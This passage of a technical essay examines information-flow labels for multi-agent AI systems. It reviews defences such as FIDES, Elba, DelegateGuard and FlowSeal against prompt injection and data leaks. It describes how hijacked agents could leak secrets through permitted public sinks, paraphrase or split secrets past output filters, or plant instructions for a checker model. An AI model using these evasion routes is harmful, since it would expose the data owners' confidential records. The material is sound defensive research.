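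The sender can therefore mail Ben the review only if the analyst never reads the thread.

If the readers were combined by union instead, Mara, Ben and Lena could all read the full review. Ben could then read material from Lena's mails, and Lena could read customer records. An agent could even make the thread public by merging it with a public web page, since the union would include everyone. Intersecting the influencers would be just as bad. The supplier and the sales staff have no members in common, so a review of the contracts and the database would appear to have no outside influence.

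Even with the check on readers, prompt injection can still make an agent send a message, but the data can reach only people allowed to read it, as Costa and colleagues point out. The record of who influenced the data supports a separate check, for example that the supplier's text did not influence the choice of recipient.

Some systems replace the set of influencers with a rank. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they work as labels. CaMeLoT gives each value one of four trust ranks, and a derived value takes the lowest rank among its inputs. A rank can show that the review contains untrusted material, but not which supplier it came from. This matters if one supplier's contract later turns out to be poisoned.

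Labels on data also miss what an action reveals. Suppose the analyst mails Ben a standard greeting only if the thread mentions late deliveries. The greeting contains nothing from the thread, but Ben learns something about the thread from whether the greeting arrives. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Costa and colleagues prove that their label checks can control direct flows, but acknowledge that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may still infer a little. Preventing that would essentially mean forbidding an agent from taking publicly visible actions after it has read anything secret.

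### Ranked labels in office software

Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Office programs, uses a simpler rule. Microsoft says that when Copilot creates a document from several labelled files, the document inherits the label with the highest priority. This matches Denning's join when everyone who may read files with a higher label, such as "Highly Confidential", may also read files with a lower one, such as "General". The rule can fail when each label allows a reader whom the other excludes. If one label lets Mara and Ben read a file and another lets Mara and Lena, the merged document will be open to either Ben or Lena, who was not allowed to read one of the sources.

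A result can also reach a group whose members have different permissions. Channel Agent answers questions in a Teams channel. According to Microsoft's documentation, it checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of everyone in the channel, so it may summarise files that some members can't open. The person asking gets a warning, and administrators can turn the agent off. Under Costa and colleagues' rule, the answer could go to the channel only if every member is allowed to read it.

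Some labels never reach the result. Files don't inherit the label of the team or site that holds them, and Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats. But if Copilot can't apply an inherited label to a document, for example because the document is read-only, it doesn't add the text.

### Letting each owner relax its own restriction

A label that lists only Mara as a reader doesn't show whose permission would let Ben read the review. Myers and Liskov keep a separate policy for each owner of the data. Suppose the purchasing department owns the contracts, the sales department owns the database, and Lena owns the thread. The review's label is then

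{Purchasing: Mara, Ben, Lena; Sales: Mara, Ben; Lena: Mara, Lena}

Each name before a colon is an owner, and the names after it are the readers that owner permits. Joining two labels keeps every policy from both. A person may read the data only if every owner permits it, so the effective readers are still the intersection of the owners' reader lists, which here contains only Mara.

Lena's policy is the only one that excludes Ben. If she adds him to it, he may read the review. Mara and the sales department can't do this for her. Lena can't open the customer records to anyone, because she can change only her own policy. If the policies were merged into one list of owners and one list of readers, nobody could tell which owner's policy excludes Ben, or which owner to ask for access.

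The merged data may have no permitted reader at all. Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, give the example of Bob, who enters his tax data in a program called WebTax. The program combines it with a secret database that belongs to the firm Preparer. The intermediate results have the label

{Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}

Neither Bob nor Preparer may read them. WebTax can still work on them, because in this model information leaks only when it leaves the system. Once the tax form is finished, a small part of WebTax that acts with Preparer's authority removes Preparer's policy so that Bob can read the form. Bob doesn't have to trust WebTax with his data, because WebTax has no authority to remove his policy.

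An analyst could likewise merge sources that no single employee may read together. Myers and Liskov rely on a compiler that checks the program before it runs. For an agent, software outside the model would have to keep the labels and enforce them on every route by which data can leave. The owners would also need to be reachable, because a review with three owners may have to wait for the slowest to respond.

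### Purposes, dates and duties

Data often comes with restrictions other than a list of readers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings* sets out how US officials must mark documents that draw on classified sources. If one source is "Secret" and another "Confidential", the new document is "Secret". If the sources' secrecy ends on different dates, the latest date applies. If a source gives no end date, the official normally uses 25 years from the source's own date. The official must also list the sources, but doesn't copy over the reasons for classifying them.

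The cautious choice is the latest date when the dates mark the end of secrecy, but the earliest when they mark the end of permission to use the data. For example, if Mara may use the database until June and the contracts until December, she may use a review based on both only until June. A label with a single "expiry" field would not distinguish between these two kinds of date.

| What the label records | Rule for merging | How settled it is |
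|---|---|---|
| Readers | intersection | established in systems that follow Denning |
| Influencers | union | established in systems that follow Denning |
| Secrecy level and end of secrecy | highest level, latest date | official rule for US classified documents |
| End of permission to use | earliest date | cautious choice, no general standard |
| Purposes | intersection, if everyone defines them the same way | no general standard |
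| Duties to keep or delete | sometimes impossible to combine | no general standard |

A merged result could keep only the purposes that all its sources allow, just as it keeps only the readers they all allow. But somebody has to decide whether "choosing a supplier" falls within "improving customer service", and two departments may disagree. Purposes are also harder to enforce than readers. The mail gate can check that a message goes to Ben, but not whether he uses the review to choose a supplier or to find customers for his own business.

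Duties are harder still. An agent can obey every restriction on readers by not sharing the data, whereas a duty to delete requires it to act. Suppose one source has to stay on file until at least time k₁ and another until k₂, and deletion deadlines d₁ and d₂ also apply. A document that contains both can comply only if

max(k₁, k₂) ≤ min(d₁, d₂)

If the company must keep supplier evaluations for seven years and delete customer records after 90 days, no single deletion date for the whole review satisfies both rules. The company could store the customer details separately and delete them on time, or someone with authority over both rules could decide which takes precedence. The company also has to decide whether a sentence such as "three customers complained" is still a customer record.

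Merging can create a secret that none of the sources contained. The US rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that the individual items don't. For example, delivery dates from ten public notices might show that a supplier is running out of money. Denning's join can't detect this, because it uses only the sources' labels and gives the same label whatever the program does with the data. Someone has to recognise what the combination reveals and add a restriction.

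### Labels from another organisation

The join works only if all labels belong to one ordered system. Suppose the supplier marks a contract "Restricted", meaning only named partners may see it, while in Mara's company "Restricted" means any employee may. Because the words match, it is easy to miss that the rules differ. Copilot can read its own organisation's labels but not those of others. When people share files across organisations, the label travels as metadata, but Microsoft's *Summary and resources* notes that only encryption secures the content.

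Even within one organisation, agents may use different rules. Microsoft warns in its labelling guidance that each development team decides for itself which label takes precedence unless the organisation specifies how agents' output inherits labels.

Two companies can agree on a translation table that maps each foreign label to a local one at least as strict. A label without an entry should block release until someone checks it. Decentralised labels make this easier because each company can keep its own policy on the data without agreeing on a common ranking, but both still have to identify people the same way. For example, Mara's company can't apply the supplier's policy if it can't tell which of its employees the supplier means by "account manager".

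Data must also keep its label when it is sent out for processing and comes back. Myers and Liskov warn that data could lose its restrictions in such a round trip when two computers enforce labels separately. For example, if the analyst sends Lena's mails to an outside translation agent and treats the reply as new, unrestricted text, the translation loses the thread's label.

### Why a language model spreads labels so widely

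A tool can inspect an ordinary program's code and show that a particular output doesn't depend on a particular input. But suppose the analyst reads all three sources and then writes a paragraph about contract prices. Even if the paragraph doesn't mention the thread, the thread may have influenced which prices the model chose or how harshly it judged them. Telling the model to ignore the thread doesn't prove that it did. Costa and colleagues therefore give every response the join of all the labels in the model's input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls more precise tracking of labels through a language model an open problem.

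This assumption affects everything an agent does later, because its earlier messages remain in its input. After reading the contracts, Mara's assistant can still write to Ben and Lena. After opening the database, it can write only to Ben, and after opening the thread, it can write to neither. If Mara then asks it to invite Ben to lunch, the invitation also carries the thread's label, so the assistant can't send it. A sub-agent's report also carries its label, so an assistant that never opened the thread becomes restricted once it reads the analyst's review. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end result "label explosion", in which every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

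People who write classified documents can avoid some of this by marking each paragraph according to its own source. A cover letter can state that it becomes unclassified when the reader removes the enclosure. A model that has read all the sources can't safely mark its paragraphs separately, because any of them may depend on any source.

Label checks can stop agents from completing many legitimate tasks. When Girrens and Wang switched them on in SPA, attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark fell to zero, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version of the benchmark with several linked requests, that share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss came from the rules on influencers, because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information.

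### When a source is withdrawn after the summary exists

Suppose Lena withdraws access to her thread at 10:00, after the draft of the review is finished. The join doesn't handle this case, because it computes a label when data is merged and has no step for a later withdrawal. In Myers and Liskov's 1997 model, the label on an existing value can't change, and a program can only make a copy with a new label. If the draft's label lists Mara as a reader of Lena's data, it will still list Mara after Lena withdraws access.

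A label could instead contain a reference to the thread, and the monitor could look up the thread's current readers whenever someone opens the draft. Withdrawals would then take effect immediately, but nobody could open the draft while the mail server was down. Policies that name groups offer part of this benefit, since removing Mara from a group ends her access without changing any label. But Myers and Liskov assume that people rarely revoke group memberships, whereas access for sub-agents may change every few minutes.

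The company also has to find every result that used the thread. The US source lists help, but a document based on an earlier compilation cites only that compilation, so an investigator has to follow the citations from one document to the next. When officials reclassify information, they must notify all known authorised holders. Agent software could keep similar records, covering the analyst's working text and any slides made from the review.

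The company then has four ways to handle the draft:

| Response | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | nobody can reuse the copies the company finds | also destroys work based on the other sources, and perhaps evidence or records the company must keep |
| Freeze it | stops reading and forwarding, and is reversible | Mara's task stops until someone decides |
| Recompute it without the thread | Ben may read the new review | loses facts that only the thread contained, and the old draft still exists |
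| Keep it | Mara's work continues | Lena's information stays in use |

Whether to keep the draft depends on why access ended. If Lena only wants to stop agents from reading her future mail, keeping it is reasonable, because the analyst obtained the material under a valid grant and the old label still prevents Ben from seeing it. If nobody had the right to share the thread, keeping the draft would preserve the benefit of the mistake, so the company should delete the draft and recompute the review.

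If a contract was poisoned, the review that used it may be false, and restricting who can read the review won't correct it. The company should produce a new review without that contract. It should also freeze the old draft and let only investigators open it, since they may need it as evidence.

Recomputing works only with a new analyst that doesn't inherit the old one's memory. The new analyst's task should also come from Mara's original request. If the assistant has read the thread and tells the analyst to look for late deliveries, it passes on what Lena wrote. Anyone who has both versions can compare them and guess what the thread contributed, although a model's wording also varies between runs.

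Freezing is the safest first step because the company can still choose any of the other three options afterwards. Each grant should state whether one grantor's consent is enough. The choice would also be easier if each grant stated in advance what happens to results when the grant ends. For example, Lena could have allowed the analyst to use her thread on condition that any unsent review be recomputed if she withdrew access.

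## How can restrictions on merged data be relaxed without leaks?

Label creep happens when restrictions build up as agents combine labelled data, until they block useful actions. The join only adds restrictions, so once Mara's assistant has read Lena's thread, it can't invite Ben to lunch.

Labels can also spread further than the data does. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that gives each command a single label, which combines the labels of all its inputs. If the shell opens a file without reading it, the output still gets that file's label. A later command that reads the output gets the label too.

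### How much a better structure helps

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how much label creep a designer can avoid by arranging the agents differently. They simulated more than 9,000 tasks without running a language model. Each task was a random graph of 4 to 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. Some calls introduced a "high" label, and any agent that received high-labelled data kept the label until the end of the task. They measured lost utility as the share of calls that either introduced the high label or ran under it, since a strict policy might block those calls.

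The comparison covered four standard networks (a full mesh, a ring, a star with an orchestrator at the centre, and a hierarchy) and five random ones. Denser networks, meaning those with a larger share of the possible direct links, lost less utility. Across the nine networks, the rank correlation between density and lost utility was -0.96, where -1 would mean that a denser network always lost less. In a sparse network, a message has to pass through other agents, and each of those agents picks up the message's label.

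However, the choice of network explains only part of the loss. When 4 of the 20 calls were sensitive, those calls alone counted as a 20% loss in any network. Compared with an ideal network, which has exactly the links the task needs, the star lost about 5 percentage points more, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3.

Spreading a task over more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent's separate memory keeps labels apart. But in the densest networks, the number of links to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents, from 10 links in a full mesh of 5 agents to 190 in one of 20. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents helped as well. Gregory and colleagues conclude that structure alone can't prevent the loss, since it occurs even in the ideal network. Their measure counts every high-labelled call as lost, though a real policy would allow many of them, so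 it is better for comparing networks than for predicting how many tasks would fail.

In Mara's system, the sub-agents communicate through the assistant. If the analyst instead gives the review directly to the sender, the assistant doesn't pick up the thread's label and can still write to Ben about lunch. But the sender then has a review that it isn't allowed to send to Ben.

### Keeping data in variables

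FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, limits label creep by hiding restricted data from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the conversation keeps its old label. If the model uses that name in a later tool call, the software inserts the data, checks the call against the policy, and runs it if the policy allows it.

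Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model requests the emails and gets only a variable name. It then has a second, isolated model with no tools summarise the emails and store the result in another variable, whose name it passes to the messaging tool. An instruction hidden in the emails can distort the summary, but it can't change the recipient, because the planning model never reads the emails or the summary.

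For some tasks, the planning model needs information about the hidden data. For instance, it may have to create a calendar entry only if one of the emails contains a meeting request. FIDES lets it query the isolated model with a fixed set of allowed answers, such as yes or no. The software restricts the reply to those answers and records the restriction in the label. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer influence an action while still blocking free text from the same source.

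Restricting answers to yes or no limits how much each one can reveal, but not how many questions the model can ask. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the labels don't track the number of questions. Thirty-four yes-or-no answers are enough to convey a ten-digit phone number. If a policy lets these answers reach people who may not read the source, it also needs to count them, as the shared ledgers do for purchases.

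The guarantee doesn't cover implicit flows, such as the greeting to Ben that depends on what the thread says, but Girrens and Wang's plan checker does. If a condition depends on confidential data, every step that runs only under that condition inherits the data's label, so the checker would reject the greeting. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, warns that ignoring such flows weakens a guarantee most where data and control are interchangeable, because leaks through control can be efficient there. Agents fit that description well, since a model can turn any text it reads into its next action.

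Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated workplaces. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded. (The benchmark's own scoring counted three, which they reviewed and judged harmless or misclassified.) With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against an ordinary agent, so hiding data helps but the policy checks provide the guarantee. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them:

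| Workplace | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES thus recovered about a fifth of the task completion lost to the checks. Part of the remaining loss occurs because the model has difficulty handling variables. Even with the checks off, FIDES's completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's. (The paper's introduction gives this loss as 6.3%, which doesn't match its results.) The reasoning model o1 handled variables better and raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose less. But in banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks require the agent to choose its next action based on the data it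 reads, and a better model wouldn't remove that requirement.

We can't conclude much about Mara's problem from the test, because it hid data only when the source was untrusted, not when the data was confidential, and it didn't use the forced yes-or-no answers. If her assistant kept Lena's thread in a variable, it could still write to Ben about other things. But a summary of the thread would keep the thread's label, so the mail tool wouldn't send it to him.

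### Giving a sub-agent its own label

The isolated model in FIDES has no tools, so it can't look anything up while it works on restricted data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) instead lets a sub-agent keep its tools and relies on labels to restrict it. The paper's system, Elba, has the model act by writing short Haskell programs. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it uses an operation the developer hasn't allowed.

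For information flow, Elba uses an existing Haskell library called LIO, which gives each running computation a current label. The label rises whenever the computation reads restricted data, and LIO blocks writes to any destination that the label doesn't permit. A parent agent can run a sub-agent in a separate compartment, where the sub-agent's label can rise without affecting the parent's. The parent gets back a sealed result, which it can pass to a tool that checks the label, but opening the result raises the parent's label.

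Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language enforces for every program that passes the type checker also holds for programs that call agents. In the proof, they replace each agent call with an ordinary program that queries the model, checks the code it returns and runs it. Since the result is an ordinary program in the same language, it has the same guarantees. This assumes that the whole system, including the code around the agents, is written in that language. The developer also has to write the policy correctly, because the type checker will enforce a bad policy too.

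In tests with four models from 2026, Elba completed 8 to 10 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies on and no attack, compared with 14 to 18 without policies. CaMeL, Google DeepMind's design, completed 4 to 6 with its policies on. Each system enforced its own policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sealed results. Elba also took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because its agents call the model again as they read new data.

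All four models resisted the benchmark's ordinary attacks even without policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a sub-agent that always obeys, by replacing its task with the attacker's text:

| | With policies | Without policies |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks resisted, out of 735 for each model | 735 | 425–621 |
| Tasks completed under attack, out of 735 | 294–351 | 494–558 |

The policies stopped every attack, as the design should ensure, but the agents completed at most 48% of their tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such a system can still reduce how often people have to approve actions, since they only need to review the blocked ones.

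In Mara's case, the analyst could read all three sources in a compartment and return a sealed review. The assistant could pass the review to the sender without reading it, so the assistant's own label wouldn't change. Compartments stop labels from spreading to other work in this way, but they don't loosen the label on the review itself. If the sender tried to mail it to Ben, the mail tool would still refuse because Lena's policy excludes him.

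### Estimating which inputs mattered

The standard join assumes that everything a model reads influences everything it writes. If the analyst's review would have been the same without the thread, the thread's label restricts it unnecessarily. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which inputs influenced a response and then has the model write it again from those inputs alone. The new response needs only the labels of those inputs.

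This is safer than removing a label, because the model that writes the second version never reads the omitted text. The thread could still affect which inputs the system keeps, so a small indirect leak remains possible. The method also requires extra computation, and it doesn't help when the user wants facts that appear only in the omitted source. If only the thread mentions the late deliveries, the system must either keep the thread's label or leave the deliveries out.

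*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how strongly each part of the input affects the output. A language model represents text as lists of numbers. GIF slightly changes the numbers for one passage and calculates how much the probabilities for the model's next token change. If they barely change, the passage has little influence on that token. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction and 27 to the employer's hiring criteria.

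The bound behind the method is

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ) + o(τ)

Here U is a small random change to the passage, and τ is its variance. Y is the model's next token, and I(U; Y) is how much information Y gives about U. Each λᵢ measures how strongly a change in one direction affects the output. The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. Štorek and colleagues checked the proof by computer in the proof language Lean.

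The proof covers only very small changes to the input, and removing Lena's thread would be a large one. A model's output may barely change when a passage is altered slightly, yet be quite different when the passage is removed. A low score therefore suggests, but does not guarantee, that the thread had little influence.

Finding confidential data also proved harder than finding attacks. Štorek and colleagues tested how well GIF's ranking of influential tokens separates runs that broke a rule from runs that didn't, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the 50 most influential tokens, the average score across six models was 0.91 and 0.92 on two prompt-injection benchmarks but 0.75 on a privacy-leak benchmark. The researchers also told the system in advance which tokens were private or malicious.

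GIF needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies usually don't provide for commercial models, but a small stand-in model can do the analysis instead. On AgentDojo, a stand-in with 0.6 billion parameters gave almost the same detection results as the original models, one of which was 200 times larger. But AgentDojo tests prompt injection, so it is unclear whether a stand-in is equally good at finding privacy leaks. The formal bound also covers only the stand-in's behaviour, not that of the model that wrote the text.

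*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with graded ones that estimate how much an output reveals about each source. GIF could supply those estimates, but someone would still have to choose the level below which Ben may read the review. That choice is difficult because even one bit can matter a great deal, such as whether the supplier is about to lose its contract.

### Release by an owner or a rule

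Declassification is an authorised relaxation of the restrictions on who may read a piece of data. Decentralised labels guarantee that no owner's restriction is removed without that owner's permission. Asking for permission causes delays and interruptions, and owners can make mistakes. For example, Lena may approve a review without noticing that it quotes a remark she made in confidence.

A rule can allow data to be released without someone approving each release. For example, Lena could agree in advance that an agent may tell Ben how many deliveries were late, as a number from 0 to 20, once for each supplier review. Ordinary code can check the format and count the releases. But someone has to foresee the need for the rule, and checking the format doesn't guarantee that the number is correct. A hijacked analyst could use the number to encode other information, though each release can carry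 only one of 21 values.

Costa and colleagues describe another kind of rule, which lets an agent send confidential data if only trusted input influenced its decision to do so. Researchers call a property of this kind robust declassification. If Mara's own request names Ben and the supplier's contract didn't influence the choice of recipient, the system can treat the message as intentional. This protects Lena from the supplier but not from Mara, who may choose to share the thread without Lena's consent.

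### Why someone has to check the content

Once an owner or a rule has permitted a destination, an agent might send more there than anyone intended. DelegateGuard can't prevent this, because it ignores the content and length of messages. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that no such monitor can stop a leak through a permitted destination that outsiders can see.

The proof swaps one message for another. Suppose an agent may post comments on a public code review, and the monitor allows it to post "This function needs a test." If the agent instead posts the details of an unpublished security flaw and everything else stays the same, the monitor has to allow that comment too, because it doesn't examine the text. Anyone who can see the code review can then read the secret.

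The argument holds only if both comments have the same labels. That can happen because the grant allows the secret's label at that sink, or because the agent leaves the label off, as it could in DelegateGuard's prototype. If software outside the model tracked labels reliably and the policy barred the secret's label from public comments, the monitor would block the second comment. Reliable labels therefore protect data that should never reach a sink. They don't help when an agent is allowed to send only some facts from a source, because the permitted and forbidden messages then have the same label.

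The experiments fit the proof. The attacks that got past DelegateGuard all used the public code review. Tran-Truong and colleagues then tried 84 attacks on three further workflows with public sinks, and 36 succeeded. When they treated all legitimate sinks as private, none succeeded.

An output monitor reads the messages instead. The one that Tran-Truong and colleagues tested blocked every message that contained a known secret marker, wherever the message was going. It therefore also stopped legitimate tasks that required an agent to give confidential content to someone who was allowed to have it. In tests of whole workflows, agents completed 20% of harmless tasks with the output monitor and all of them with DelegateGuard. The test with 26 attacks shows the same trade-off:

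| | Attacks that leaked, out of 26 | Legitimate tasks blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 18 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 |

Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining the two and checking content only at sinks that outsiders can see. They haven't built this combination, but in their five tasks it should stop the three leaks without blocking the four tasks with private sinks. The filter they tested only had to find a known marker. Real secrets would be harder to catch, because an agent can paraphrase a secret, translate it or spread it over several comments.

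### Letting a model decide

A language model can recognise some paraphrases that a simple filter misses. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that intercepts every attempt to write or share data. FlowSeal allows messages to recipients the data's owner trusts and stops messages to blocked recipients. For any other recipient, if the agent has read protected records, FlowSeal sends those records and the proposed message to a separate model. This model doesn't see the agent's conversation and can answer only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

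The answer is deliberately short because an explanation could reveal the protected data. The checker has to block false statements about a record as well as true ones. If it blocked only true statements, someone could try "three late deliveries", then "four", and learn the number from which one was refused. Its instructions therefore cover messages that confirm or deny what is in a record.

If the checker blocks a message, the agent can ask the owner for permission. The request lists the records, recipient, purpose and channel. A summary of two records needs permission for both. The agent can also ask for a version with the protected information removed.

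Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal stops agents from sending protected information to unauthorised recipients as long as the checker makes no mistakes. In their tests, which included people trying to talk an agent into disclosing private records, 0% to 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked. Agents using FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five defences that rely on instructions to the model.

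These results don't cover prompt injection, which Shim and colleagues leave to other defences. A hijacked agent writes the text that the checker reads, so it could include instructions for the checker. Separating the two models prevents the agent's conversation from misleading the checker, but the checker still reads the agent's message. A model's approval is therefore much weaker than a label check by ordinary code, and it suits data whose owner can tolerate an occasional leak.

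### Sending the review to Ben

Only Lena has to consent, because the other owners already let Ben read their data. If the company treats every participant in a thread as an owner, Mara must consent too, but she does so by asking for the review to be sent.

| Remedy | Can the assistant still write to Ben about other things? | Can a review that used the thread go to Ben? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the thread in a variable | yes | no |
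| Let the analyst work under its own label | yes, unless it opens the sealed review | no |
| Rewrite the review from the inputs that mattered | yes, if it never read the thread | only the new version, and only if it omits the thread |
| Ask Lena to release the information | yes, if it never read the thread | yes, if she agrees |

Asking Lena for consent could itself cause a leak. She should know what she is releasing, but the review also draws on the customer database, which she is not allowed to read. Showing her the whole review would leak customer records.

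The system can avoid this by keeping the thread separate from the start. One analyst writes the review from the contracts and the database, and Ben may read that review without anyone's consent. A second analyst reads only the thread and answers a question from Mara's original request, such as how many deliveries were late. Its answer carries only the thread's label, so Lena may read it. The software shows her the exact sentence and lets her decide whether to share it with Ben.

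If Lena agrees, ordinary code adds the sentence to the review. No model should rewrite the combined text afterwards, because the result would no longer be the sentence she approved. The second analyst also never reads the contracts, so an instruction hidden in one can't change the answer unless someone quoted the contract in the thread.

This arrangement requires an extra sub-agent and produces a less fluent review. For example, the first analyst can't use the late deliveries to interpret the contract prices, so Mara or Ben has to make that connection. If Mara wants a single analyst to weigh all three sources, Lena's restriction applies to the whole review. Lena would then have to approve text she isn't allowed to read, or the sales department would have to let her read the customer records in it.

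If Lena refuses or doesn't reply, the sender can mail the first analyst's review as it stands. It shouldn't add a note that information about deliveries is missing, since that would tell Ben that the thread contains some. If she agrees, her approval should cover only sending that sentence to Ben in this review. The mail gate should compare the outgoing text with the text she approved and check just before sending that she hasn't changed her mind.
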